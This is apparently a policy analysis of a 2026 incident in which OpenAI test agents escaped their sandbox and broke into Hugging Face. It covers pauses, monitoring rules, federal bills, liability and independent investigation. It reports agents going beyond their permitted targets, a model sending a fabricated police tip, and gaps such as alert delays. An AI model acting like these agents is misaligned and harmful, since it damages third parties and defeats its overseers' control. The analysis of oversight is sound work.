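OpenAI stopped more of its work, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then decided case by case what could restart. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

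The new rules address several causes of the July accident. Breaching one workload or shared service should no longer be enough for an agent to reach the internet or another internal network. OpenAI must now monitor all training and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which may have reached the company's critical level of cyber ability, it must monitor all use with tools. Before the accident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and its main training runs, which it considered riskier than evaluations.

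OpenAI also has clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The new rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, unlike the advice that allowed a run to continue after June's port scan.

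The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before anyone pauses a run. That would have been soon enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents took most of a day to extend their control from one machine to several groups of machines. It may be too slow for faster agents. OpenAI eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically. The system's effectiveness also depends heavily on which alerts rank as most severe, because a port scan might not.

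Both companies can rewrite these rules when they like. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Axios reported. When OpenAI delayed Astra, it told the administration voluntarily. No law required it to slow down or to say why.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In its announcement, neither company estimated how many tests it had missed or what they might have found.

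Anthropic's pause in external evaluations lasted at most 39 days, since it began no earlier than 23 July and evaluations had resumed by 31 August. Reuters reported that this pause lasted "several weeks", but Anthropic used that phrase about its training environments and did not say how long evaluations were paused.

Pausing tests of an unreleased model mostly delays information, because the developer can still run the same tests before release. The pause is more serious if staff keep using the model for other work while nobody is allowed to test it. OpenAI reduced this risk by pausing the models' other work as well as their evaluations, which is more expensive than stopping the tests alone but makes more sense.

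The delay most affected Astra, the model OpenAI most needed to understand. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation workloads were still waiting to move into stricter environments. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work, which means the pause had delayed some of that work too. Defenders of testing can fairly call this a drawback, but testing Astra in the old environments would also have carried the highest risk of repeating the accident.

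The pauses also produced some information. While its evaluations were stopped, Anthropic searched recent runs and found the configuration mistakes its models had been using. It also had models attack its sandboxes to find weaknesses. Those results would have been useful at any time, but the company did not look for the mistakes until another company's accident prompted it to.

A delay of five or six weeks does little harm compared with a badly designed restriction. The administration's block on AISI, for example, kept out an experienced tester without making any sandbox safer.

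### The bills in Congress

None of the four main federal bills would ban replication or escape tests. One of them, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, followed OpenAI's disclosure in July. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the other three and reports that none had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

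| Bill | Status | What distinguishes it | Likely effect on dangerous tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Introduced in July 2026 | Makers of the most powerful models must build in a way to shut them down | Neither requires nor restricts them, but could make a bad run easier to stop |
| **FRONTIER Act** (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Proposed and since revised | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Some supervision, with no binding standard for containment |
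| **MONITOR Act** (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Proposed | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model | Requires them in effect, because approval would depend on evidence |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for unintended actions against third parties | Supervises them most closely, and gives developers a financial reason to contain them |

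The MONITOR Act could increase the number of hazardous tests. A developer that needs approval has to show that its model is safe enough. A failed attack in a simulation is weak evidence of safety, so the developer may want to run more realistic tests. A release rule would also not protect outsiders from a prototype that nobody plans to release.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with what happened in July. An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have learned about the message board in May, but only if the staff who saw it had told them. The bill would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which might give containment time to catch up. However, most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, and models have changed a great deal in less time.

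Congress is also considering a narrower Senate bill, which would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The bill would cover some of the developers whose agents caused the accidents, but it would protect a company like Hugging Face only indirectly, because the reporting duty depends on defence contracts.

### California's lawsuit and the question of liability

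The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access without authorisation. OpenAI's staff told the agents to attack the test's own targets. The agents went beyond those targets and sometimes wrote that they had no permission, but a computer program cannot be a defendant. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the crime lies in *knowingly* hacking a website and that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear.

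California's suit against OpenAI avoids this difficulty because it is a civil case. The state is asking for an injunction, civil penalties and abatement, meaning an order to remove the danger. It alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with the rights or safety of the community. To win on this claim, the state will have to show that the company's conduct was unreasonable and caused the harm, but it should not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

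Under another California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. This is presumably why the state's allegation that the attack was foreseeable matters so much. OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed in May and June seems to support that allegation.

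In its defense, OpenAI could point out that the agents used previously unknown flaws and that it had tested its sandbox beforehand. It might also object that a public nuisance has to affect a considerable number of people, whereas the break-in mainly affected one company. The October guidance cannot have bound anyone in July, although the state could use it as evidence of what careful testers do. No court has ruled on any of this.

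Responsibility is even less clear when a developer and an outside evaluator share a test, as Anthropic and Irregular did. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies, but wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good approach for an internal review, but it doesn't settle which company would have to pay a victim. The SAFE AI Act would make the developer liable, so victims would at least know whom to sue.

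### Victims and late notification

The October guidance covers organisations that train, test or perhaps deploy agents. The Mitiga co-founder who counted the year's incidents complained in TechRadar that none of the known victims was training or testing agents when an agent reached it. The victims included Hugging Face, Australia's Medicare portal and a security vendor. The guidance recommends that developers notify such organisations, but contains little to help those organisations protect themselves.

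One line in the practices also seems too weak. The agencies advise operators to let AI systems attack their own controls only where an action outside the permitted scope could not harm "critical systems", a term that probably doesn't cover a small company's website.

Late notice makes it harder for a victim to find out what happened, because the victim may already have deleted its security logs, the only records that did not come from the developer. Many organisations keep these logs for only 90 days. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and Google took about four months to confirm Gemini's break-ins. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia.

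Existing legal deadlines would not solve this. Signatories of the EU code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and SB 53 allows 15 days for a critical safety incident. Both periods start only when the company finds out, and both reports go to a government office instead of the victim. Data-breach laws may also require notice when personal data leaks, but an agent can do a lot of harm without taking personal data.

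A NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, attended by more than 400 people, identified a need for stronger contract terms on notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such terms would help a developer's customers, but Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that covered the test, and most third parties that an agent happens to reach won't have one with its developer either.

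### Who gets to investigate

Hugging Face could reconstruct much of the attack from its own records, but it could not tell why the agents had done it and had to ask OpenAI for details. Others in the industry were asking too. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a technical report but would not say when it would be released. OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review.

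The report appeared about a month later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it contained almost no direct quotes of the models' reasoning and nothing about what OpenAI's employees had been thinking. OpenAI's blog post of the same day did quote the models. The omission of the employees' thinking is more serious, because nobody outside the company has been able to check their decisions to let the tests continue and then restart them.

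METR has proposed independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in helps show what these would need. They would have to cover subjects outside that investigation's agreed scope, especially the incidents in training and OpenAI's own response. Investigators would need to interview employees, read internal messages from before the accident, and choose for themselves which dates to examine. They would also need a way to publish their findings without the company's permission, perhaps with a neutral reviewer to remove real security secrets.

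Developers have accepted outside investigators, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did with METR, but on terms they negotiate. The October guidance also encourages companies to work with independent auditors. On the related subject of pacing, Anthropic has written that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate it "as soon as possible".

There are reasonable objections to giving investigators a legal right of entry. Investigators would see unreleased models and unpatched flaws, which are valuable to thieves, and employees may speak less freely if their words could be used in a lawsuit. Anthropic called its own review a "blameless postmortem", a practice in which staff can admit mistakes without fear of punishment. Aviation has long faced the same problem. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes without deciding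 who is legally at fault, and plaintiffs cannot use its final report as evidence in a suit for damages. AI has no equivalent body, so METR can investigate an accident only if the company that caused it agrees.
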